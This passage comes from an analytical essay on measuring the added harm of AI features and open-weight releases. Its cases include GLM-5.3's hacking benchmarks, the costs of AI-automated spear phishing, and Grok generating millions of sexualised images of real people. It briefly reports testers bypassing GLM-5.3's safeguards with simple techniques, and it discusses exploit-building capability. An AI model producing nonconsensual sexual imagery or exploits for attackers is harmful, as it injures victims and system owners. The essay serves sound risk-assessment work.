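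*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month, found a very different result for tasks done on a computer. It recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for written tests, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience for longer coding tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks. A chatbot can answer a written question, but the user still has to do laboratory work by hand, which is where most of Active Site's participants failed.

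### Two releases that rested on benchmark comparisons

Uplift studies are slow. Active Site, for example, published its results six months after its trial ended. Developers usually have less time than that to decide on a release, so they compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that the models attempt themselves.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared them with existing models. Because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, the company's researchers tested a version altered to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Their paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, reports that even this version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss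 might "marginally increase biological capabilities" but did not substantially advance what such models could do. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release.

The comparison with o3 concerns absolute risk, because it places gpt-oss below a fixed threshold. Only the comparison with other open-weight models concerns marginal risk, and in that comparison "similar" meant similar scores. OpenAI had good reason to test the worst case, and it acknowledged a possible small increase when it could have claimed none. But the assessment didn't measure whether a person would get further with gpt-oss than with the open models already available.

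Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, faced the same choice with two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026), the company explains that it asked whether releasing them would add "material incremental risk" to what existing open-weight models already posed. It ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations to look for problems, and studied the worst that someone could do by training the models further. On its own tests, the models performed in line with other open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

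The company also wrote that it is not enough for a model to leave the frontier of dangerous capability unchanged. Because Inkling handles images and sound and is easy to customise, the company considered whether it might make an existing capability easier to use. This goes beyond comparing scores and answers the objection based on the sexual images in Kapoor and colleagues' assessment, where the capability was old but had become much easier to use. However, the evidence still came mostly from tests of the model. The company also gave no figure for a "material" increase, so an outsider can't tell how large an increase would have stopped the release.

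### GLM-5.3 and the meaning of "similar"

Hacking made the argument over open weights more urgent in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could independently build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw in software to break in). Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find such flaws, and published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with selected security partners.

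On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. They got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and had chosen to withhold Mythos Preview.

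Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for GLM-5.3's success rate is 63% to 127% of Mythos Preview's. That supports calling the two models "similar" fairly well, though repeated attempts at the same problems would make the true interval wider.

Inkling's results suggested a low marginal risk because it resembled models that any criminal could already download. GLM-5.3 instead resembled Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from criminals, so the closer it comes to that model, the more its release may have added to the risk. To find out how much, a tester would compare GLM-5.3 with the best tools that criminals had the day before its release, such as its predecessor GLM-5.2.

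How close GLM-5.3 comes to Anthropic's models also depends on the test. In August, Baptista and Chen reported Z.AI's own figures, which compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later and stronger model than Mythos Preview.

| What the models had to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find security flaws and confirm them (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turn flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
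| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was well behind at exploiting flaws, and a flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it. Quoting only the first row would leave this out and make the models look equal. Axios followed the same announcement in August with the headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

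Even from the ExploitBench figures, it is hard to tell how many attacks a model can complete. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as testing whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a flaw. According to Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the score averages how much of each of the 41 tasks the model covered, so a score of 54.4% does not mean that it completed 54.4% of the attacks. Such averages can hide large differences in how often models achieve the most severe outcome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, achieved that outcome on none of the 41 tasks, while the top closed models achieved it on 20.

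Government testers had found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that model's hacking abilities "similar" to those of Claude Opus 4.6, based on combined benchmark scores. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, agreed for tasks that test a single skill. But on AISI's longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was three months older. AISI put the overall lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

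Long simulated attacks are closer to real ones because the model must complete many steps in a row, and one failure can stop it. The security company Irregular ran 13 of them with GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting an attack as completed after one success is reasonable if an attacker can easily try again, but generous if the attacker has only one chance.

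### What happened after the release

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has defended open-weight models throughout this dispute. The newsletter's April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that these models had been better at keeping pace on key benchmarks than at working reliably in varied situations. If so, benchmark comparisons will tend to exaggerate what an open-weight model adds in practice. Active Site's trial supports the general point, since chatbots that outscored experts on biology benchmarks gave novices only modest help in the laboratory.

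In early October, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert concluded that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. There was little public evidence by then that much had changed since the GLM-5.3 release.

A run of serious security flaws that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive period while the whole industry changed how it maintains software, and gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

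Lambert was right to ask about results in practice, but they are hard to interpret without a control group. A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, and a bad month is weak evidence of danger, because attackers need time to prepare and rarely announce which model they used. Defenders were also using closed models to search for flaws, so a surge in reported flaws may partly reflect defenders finding them first.

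Lambert also pointed out that it takes much more than an exploit to cause actual harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. That may be easy for a criminal group that already runs scam websites but hard for a lone beginner.

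Another strong argument for open release is that closed models can fail people under attack. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had declined to help. People defending a system can run an open-weight model on their own machines, without asking its developer for permission during an emergency. An uplift study that tests only attackers would miss this benefit. A fuller study would also give the model to defenders and count how many attacks they stop.

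At the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, listed several weeks of incidents, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Their list mixes attacks with ordinary failures, such as a router upgrade that grounded flights, and it names the victims but not the attackers' tools. To use such a loss as evidence for or against open weights, investigators would first have to establish which model the attackers used, if any, and whether they would have succeeded with an older one.

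## Measuring convenience and what people would otherwise have done

In an uplift study, the researcher gives people the tools. A stalker who wants to use the free street-finding tool has to learn that it exists, install it and spend an evening getting it to work, whereas the chatbot is already on his phone. Two tools can therefore have the same success rate in a study and still lead to very different numbers of victims.

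The formula for added harm accounts for this through the diversion share, d. An assessor can get a rough idea of who would bother with each route by comparing how much trouble the routes involve. They can get an actual number by observing what people do when an easy route opens or closes, though usually for a different activity from the one being assessed.

### Pricing each route

*Friction* is the time, money, skill, effort and exposure that a route requires of its user. An assessor can measure effort by counting steps, and should also check whether people know the tool exists, since they can't use it otherwise. The table gives invented figures for four ways to find an address from a photo.

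| | Chatbot feature | Free tool | Hobbyist forum | Private investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| User's own time | 2 minutes | 4 hours | 30 minutes, then a three-day wait | 1 hour, then a week's wait |
| Skill | None | Installing and configuring software | Inventing a believable story | None |
| Steps | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| People who know of it | 70% | 3% | 10% | 95% |
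| Who could report the user | The chatbot's company | Nobody | Anyone on the forum | The investigator |

To fill in the time row, the assessor assigns volunteers to a route and starts the clock before they install anything. The clock stops when a volunteer has an address or gives up, and the assessor notes the step at which each person gave up. The money row should include any equipment or subscription that an ordinary user wouldn't already have. The assessor should measure awareness in a separate survey and, before naming any tool, ask people how they would work out where someone took a photo, because some people will claim to know a tool once they hear its name.

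Time and money can be combined into one figure by putting a dollar value on the user's time. If an hour is worth $20, a search costs about 67 cents with the chatbot, $80 with the free tool and $620 with the investigator. By this measure, the free tool costs about 120 times as much as the chatbot.

The number of steps matters separately because people drop out at each one. If one person in ten gives up at each step, 90% get through the chatbot's single step but only 39% get through the free tool's nine (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). If only 3% of the people who would use the chatbot knew about the free tool, about 1% would finish with it. That estimate may be about right for someone acting on impulse, but it is far too low for a man set on finding his former partner, because he will go looking for a tool.

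A careful offender may choose the older free tool, even though it is harder to use, to reduce the risk of being caught. It runs on the user's own laptop, while the chatbot's company may keep records that the police can ask for. The company can fairly count this in its favour, but only if its users know about the records.

### When cheaper means different

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) applies this kind of pricing to police work by estimating what it would cost federal agents to track someone for 28 days. The paper responds to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device that police had attached to a suspect's car for that long. Justice Alito had written, without giving figures, that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following someone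 for weeks took a large team.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the network company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Almost all the savings come from labour. An agent costs about $50 an hour, and a beeper still needs two agents in a car around the clock. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and it has a $40 monthly fee. The estimates leave out equipment and the time agents spend studying the results.

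Bankston and Soltani proposed as a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, and that the constitutional limits on searches should then apply. Tracking with a beeper doesn't meet that threshold, because it costs a little under 40% as much as using five cars. GPS does, because it is nearly 300 times cheaper than the beeper. They admit that ten is somewhat arbitrary, but the rule is easy to apply.

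The rule concerns police powers, but an assessor could use it as a screening test. If a feature cuts the full cost of a harmful act by a factor of ten or more, as the chatbot does in the photo example, the company should have to estimate d before it cites the existing route as a reason to discount the risk. A smaller reduction would require less evidence.

Bankston and Soltani's test has the same weakness as a moving baseline. It compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, so if costs fell ninefold three times in a row, none of the falls would trigger the rule, although together they would make surveillance 729 times cheaper. An assessor who borrows the test should also apply it to the total fall in cost since a fixed year.

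### What cheap phishing changed

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment on 101 people, which first appeared in 2024. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

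According to the earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated system did both for roughly four cents. The researchers then estimated a criminal's hourly profit after subtracting what the same person could earn in an ordinary job. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks led to a payout of $136.

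| | Human experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 54% | 54% |
| Criminal's time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Profit per hour, compared with average US pay | −$31.10 | +$65.70 |
| Profit per hour, compared with average Russian pay | −$2.00 | +$94.80 |

On these figures, the two routes work equally well, but only one is worth a criminal's time. An assessment based only on click rates would have shown no marginal risk.

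The profit figures are shaky, though. The researchers took the 2.35% rate from legitimate marketing because they had no credible figure for fraud, and at their lowest rate, 0.6%, even the AI route paid less than an average American job. They also counted half an hour of expert time for every email, although everyone in that group received the same email. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the experts and the AI extends roughly 28 percentage points either way, so the experiment didn't show that the two were equally persuasive.

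A much larger test in 2026 suggests that they weren't. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran an experiment with about 7,700 participants. Personalised AI emails, which cost about three cents each, got 10% of recipients to click, compared with about 4% for generic emails. Personalised emails written by people did best, at 24%, though only 100 people received one. According to *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, the researchers used only simple models run on their own machines, and all the participants had already had security training. Both probably lowered the click rate for the AI emails.

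Even so, the less persuasive AI emails produced far more clicks. The researchers needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails by hand, and 24 people clicked. The AI system sent about 3,300, and 330 people clicked. If a gang had only those 12 hours, it could have written at most 100 of the 3,300 emails by hand, which makes d about 0.03. Nearly all of these uses of the feature would be new, even though the gang would have attacked somebody anyway, because the diversion share counts uses rather than people.

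### Five ways to estimate the diversion share

The cheapest method is to ask users what they would have done without the feature. A survey can work reasonably well for harmless uses, such as identifying an old holiday photo, but it works badly for stalking because few people will admit to it. Interviews with convicted offenders get around that problem, but they cover only offenders who got caught.

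An outage shows what people do when a feature is unavailable, rather than what they say they would do. Suppose the photo feature goes down for a day on which people would normally have misused it 1,000 times, and misuse of other tools rises by 300. That suggests a d of 0.3. The true figure may be higher, because some people who wait for the feature to come back might have switched if it had been removed permanently.

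After a permanent closure, users cannot wait for the feature to return, but they have got into the habit of using it and may look harder for a substitute than if it had never existed. The resulting d suits a decision about whether to withdraw a feature, but is probably too high for a decision about whether to launch one.

Price changes also show who switches to other tools. Suppose the company starts charging $5 a month, 400 of 1,000 abusers leave, and 100 of those 400 are then found using other tools. The diversion share is 0.25 among those who left, but it may be quite different among the 600 who paid.

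The best evidence usually comes from a staged launch, in which the company releases the feature in some randomly chosen regions before others. Suppose people in the early regions misuse the feature 1,000 times, and misuse other tools 200 fewer times than people in matching regions without it. Then d is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. The company can rarely see what happens on its competitors' tools. But if police reports or helpline calls give a reliable count of the total harm in each region, the company doesn't need d, because the difference between the regions is the added harm. A staged launch exposes some people to the harm while the company measures it, so it is hard to justify for severe harms.

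### Free access in Beijing

Making something easy doesn't guarantee that people will do it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with university students in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign websites. Tools for getting around the block were already available, free or for up to $25 a month, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

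Chen and Yang randomly assigned 1,800 students either to a control group or to a group that got a tool for bypassing internet censorship in China free for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given free access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Under 5% of students who had no further encouragement used the tool for foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the research centre Stanford SCCEI.

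Some students did get encouragement, in the form of four months of newsletters about foreign websites and news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had held back because they underestimated how much the information was worth to them, and probably not because they feared the government.

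The students who ignored the tool offer a company some reassurance that making a harmful act free and easy may add few cases if few people want to do it. But the encouraged students show that brief encouragement can create a lasting habit, and a product can provide that encouragement by suggesting a use people hadn't thought of. An assessor should therefore consider which uses a feature encourages, in addition to those it allows.

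The experiment measured how many people took up a new route, so it helps estimate U, the number of uses, more than d. Chen and Yang also cite research by Hobbs and Roberts on what happened after China suddenly blocked Instagram, which was already popular, in September 2014. Many users who wanted to keep using Instagram got tools to bypass the block, then used them to visit other blocked websites for the first time.

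### Age checks on American websites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a lot of pornography to check that visitors were adults, usually with a government identity document. Other states followed. Some large sites complied or blocked visitors from those states, while others ignored the laws, so researchers could see where people went when only some sites restricted access.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to compare these states with a weighted mix of states without such a law. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored the law were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were up 23.6%. Many other versions of the analysis gave similar results.

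Searches for the complying site fell by 51% and searches for its rival rose by 48.1%, but these percentages have different starting points, so their closeness doesn't show that almost everybody switched. If people had made 100 searches for the complying site and 40 for its rival, the rival would have gained about 19 searches while the complying site lost 51. If both sites had started at 100, the rival would have gained 48. Google's data show relative interest rather than the number of searches, so we can't tell from them which example is closer to what happened. Lang and colleagues thought that overall use had probably fallen.

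Brown, Davis and Pope had better data for this purpose in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026). They followed the browsing of about 550,000 American internet users and compared states where Pornhub, the largest site, had blocked access with states where it hadn't yet. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law and 10 stopped.

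People therefore continued about 80% of the restricted viewing by other routes, which gives a d of 0.8. Looking only at Pornhub, where viewing time fell by 54%, would have greatly overestimated the laws' effect. The pattern held for the eight weeks the researchers followed it.

The 0.8 is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that had blocked them. Their data exclude private browsing and come mostly from desktop computers, although most people view pornography on phones. The panel also had no minors, the group the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because the younger group used VPNs more. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than on those in other households, so the effect on teenagers remains unclear.

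### Restricting access to means of suicide

Public-health researchers have asked a similar question for decades, namely whether fewer people die when a government restricts access to a means of suicide, or whether the deaths happen in another way. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies in 32 countries.

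Several kinds of restriction on the means of suicide were associated with fewer suicides overall. For example, the better studies found that total suicide rates fell by between 7% and 45% after bans on highly hazardous pesticides. Some people in those countries therefore did not switch to another method, even though others remained available.

Substitution was substantial in some places. After 13 countries made household gas supplies safer, suicides by other means rose in eight of them, fell in two and stayed about the same in three. One review of barriers at particular locations found that deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, although the 86% fall at the protected sites was larger. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that deaths by another method rose after pesticide restrictions, and that the rise differed by age and sex. The rise was much smaller than the fall in poisonings, so the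 overall rate still dropped sharply.

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and most of the underlying studies were observational. A pooled analysis of seven studies found "no significant increase" in deaths at other sites, but its interval ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so, like a small uplift study, it could not rule out a large effect. Changes in total deaths also don't give a diversion share directly, because they depend on how many of the people who switched survived.

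### Why the studies disagree

In all three fields, people had an alternative, but knowing that it existed was little help in predicting how many would use it. About four-fifths of the restricted viewing continued after the American age-check laws, while very few students in Beijing used a free tool to read foreign news. Differences in what people wanted probably explain much of this gap. The American users already had a habit, and they could switch to another free website or reach the same one through a VPN. The students had little interest in foreign news until somebody introduced them to it.

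According to the Sri Lankan paper, substitution between suicide methods can also be expected to depend partly on how strong a person's intent is. Timing matters too, because a measurement taken in the first week can miss later changes in either direction. Lang and colleagues mention that over three million TikTok users moved temporarily to the Chinese app RedNote within two days when a US ban loomed. Steeg and colleagues report that in Taiwan, some increases in suicide by other methods appeared only in the longer term after pesticide bans.

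For a new feature, an assessor might start with a d of around 0.8 if people already want the harmful result and can find a near-identical free substitute with one search, and with a much lower figure if the substitute is obscure or laborious and most misuse would be impulsive. These are only starting points, because none of the studies of switching followed fraudsters or stalkers, who may be more persistent than ordinary internet users or more afraid of getting caught.

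### Determined and casual users

A determined user with money can overcome most friction by paying an investigator, hiring someone with the right skills or spending a month learning a tool. An organised group can spread the cost of setting up over many victims. The 2024 phishing paper estimated that an automated system would cost about $16,120 to build, and that a criminal at Russian wages would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost. A gang might do that, but someone with a grudge against one colleague wouldn't. A finished product that did the same job would remove the setup cost, which would help the person with the grudge most.

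The photo feature shows how much this matters in the formula. Suppose people misuse it 10,000 times in a year, 9,000 times casually and 1,000 times with determination. These figures are invented, and each address found counts as one unit of harm.

| | Casual | Determined |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses of the feature (U) | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Success with the feature (p1) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Diversion share (d) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
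| Success by the existing route (p0) | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Added addresses found | 5,130 | 83 |

For casual users, the calculation is 9,000 × (0.60 − 0.10 × 0.30), or 5,130. For determined users, it is 1,000 × (0.70 − 0.95 × 0.65), or about 83. The total is about 5,213, and casual users account for 98% of it.

A company could reach a very different answer by asking a security expert what a serious stalker would do without the feature. The expert would truthfully say that the stalker would almost certainly use something else that worked nearly as well. If the company then applied the determined group's d and p0 to all 10,000 misuses, with the average p1 of 0.61, it would get 10,000 × (0.61 − 0.95 × 0.65), or −75, and the feature would appear to make people slightly safer.

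Counting every address equally may understate the determined group, because a determined user might be planning violence while many casual users might only be curious. If the average harm from a determined user were 20 times as great, that group's total would rise from 83 units to 1,650. It would exceed the casual group's 5,130 if the multiple were above about 62.

The high d for determined users also assumes that each of them is looking for one person. Someone who sells addresses is more like the phishing gang. He might find ten addresses a month by hand and 1,000 with the feature. Although he would have been in the business anyway, 99% of his uses would be new.

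Since d is so hard to measure, the assessor should try a range of values. If the casual group's d were 0.5 instead of 0.1, that group would still add 4,050 addresses. The determined group would add 180 addresses if its d were 0.8, falling to 50 if its d were 1. The decision about a safeguard would probably be the same across these ranges. A block on photos of homes that stopped every casual user would prevent at least 4,050 addresses from being found, even if every determined user got around it.

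## Counting the effects of scale and default settings

The number of harmful uses, U in the formula for added harm, depends on *reach*, the number of people who have the feature in front of them:

U = reach × share of people who misuse it × misuses per person

A company that describes misuse as rare is talking only about the rate of misuse. Suppose an obscure website and a messaging app with half a billion users offer the same voice-copying tool. Suppose also that the tool works nine times in ten, the existing alternative works just as well, and each success does one unit of harm.

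| | Obscure website | Button in a messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 500,000,000 |
| Share who use it for fraud in a year | 40% | 0.1% |
| Frauds attempted by each of them | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful uses (U) | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Diversion share (d) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Added harm | 18,000 | 360,000 |

The app adds 20 times as much harm as the website, even though a website visitor is 400 times as likely to be a fraudster as an app user. The app has five times as many harmful uses, and a much smaller share of them would have happened anyway. Most people who try the button for fraud would never have looked for such a tool, while someone who went looking for the website would probably have found another one like it. The app would add as much harm as the website even if only one in 20,000 of its users misused the button.

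The two totals would match only if each fraud by the website's users did 20 times as much damage.

### What changes inside a large product

The misuse rate can change when a tool moves from an obscure site to a popular product, because different people see it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examined traffic to "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude. Of the visits to the ten busiest sites, 52.5% were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had saved it, and 25% came from search engines. Most visitors already knew what they wanted, whereas a button in a social network also reaches people who had never thought of making such an image.

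A feature in a well-known product also looks approved. Users may assume that the company's lawyers have checked it, and that a company would not offer a button for something seriously wrong. A site that takes payment in cryptocurrency gives no such reassurance.

If the product also publishes the results, the harm per success (h1) can rise, because strangers see the image and the victim may have to deal with their reactions. U can also rise, because anyone who sees a published result learns that the feature exists and, if the request is visible beside it, what to type.

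Large products have one safety advantage, which is that their owners can keep records, look for patterns of abuse and switch a feature off for everyone within hours. Operators of nudify sites have no wish to do this. Whether this advantage outweighs the extra reach depends on how quickly the company acts.

### The Grok image-editing case

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owned at the time. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, mention the account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. An article from *The Independent*, carried by Newswav, dates the editing feature to 29 December 2025. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

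On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine.

One person affected was a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another then asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no reply.

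xAI's safety team for Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### The nudify sites before Grok

People who wanted such images could already get them from many services. Lakatos's *A Revealing Picture* counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023. Indicator, a publication that tracks online deception, found that ten of the top nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The market was therefore large and fairly steady just before Grok's feature appeared.

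The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later found 181 sites with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month. That figure is less useful as a baseline because it covers December 2025 to March 2026, which includes the Grok episode. The Institute also counted face-swapping and general image-editing tools that lacked safeguards, which many people presumably visited for innocent reasons.

These sites were cheap and easy to use. Most gave away one to five images, then charged 10 to 50 cents for each one. Some also reached people who weren't looking for them. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in the last months of 2025, although display advertising brought in only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute's study.

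### How many images Grok made

The most quoted figure, about three million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over about 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the nonprofit, with the help of an AI tool, classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the total gives the three million estimate. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies more than 23,000 overall.

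With a random sample this large, chance has little effect on the estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the sexualised share is about 64.3% to 65.6%. The estimated number of images of children is based on only 101 cases, so its interval is wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center's definition matters much more. It counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in sexually suggestive fluid, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the Center did not examine the requests behind the images. The Center therefore could not distinguish altered photos of real people from invented characters, or tell who had consented. Three million is an estimate of sexualised images, and how many photos of real people Grok altered without consent remains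 unknown.

Other researchers found different shares, largely because they counted different things. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) looked for people in "minimal attire". Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher whose work The Star describes, analysed what Grok posted over 24 hours.

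| Who counted | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Oh | Sexualised images | 85% |

The two lowest figures are closer than they seem. In the images AI Forensics studied, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. Applying 41% to 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million, which is the safest figure to use.

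A smaller study dealt with consent more directly. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts from X users and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample may not represent the millions of other posts, but it is some evidence that much of the sexualised output came from photos of real people.

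All these counts leave out images that people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website.

### What each restriction changed

X restricted the feature twice in January 2026.

| Date | What X changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could get images from Grok's account on X | Undress people on X by paying, or on Grok's website for free |
| 14 January | Grok's account stopped putting real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Make sexual images privately in Grok's app or on its website |

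The first change required users to pay for the feature but didn't limit what it could do. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still digitally undress anyone they liked. Even so, Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell significantly, which suggests that many users wouldn't pay even a modest price.

The second change was a safeguard on the feature itself. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that it applied in every country, and that X also promised to block the generation of images of real people in bikinis where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

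The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 33,000 posts in February asking Grok to change a woman's appearance, and still over 15,000 in March, even though Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Old images were still on X in late March. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on xAI's platform.

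### Could people have used other tools?

A defender of the feature could reasonably argue that it added little and only moved an existing activity to a place where journalists could count it. Nudify sites already had millions of visitors, gave away free samples and usually produced more explicit pictures than Grok did. In December 2025, anyone who wanted a fake nude of a classmate could have got one in minutes.

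The Star reports Oh's finding that Grok posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January, while the other top five sites averaged 79. It doesn't say whether 79 was the figure for each site or for all five together, so Grok posted either about 17 or about 85 times as many as the five combined. But this comparison covers only public images. Nudify sites can also make images for private use, which outsiders cannot count, and they may have made more in total than Grok.

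The defence that similar tools already existed fails if most of Grok's images would not have been made without Grok, and the timing suggests they would not have been. Visits to leading nudify sites had grown by 4% in six months. Then, over New Year, Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days of a new feature and a celebrity's joke. Demand for undressed images of strangers is very unlikely to have risen that fast on its own.

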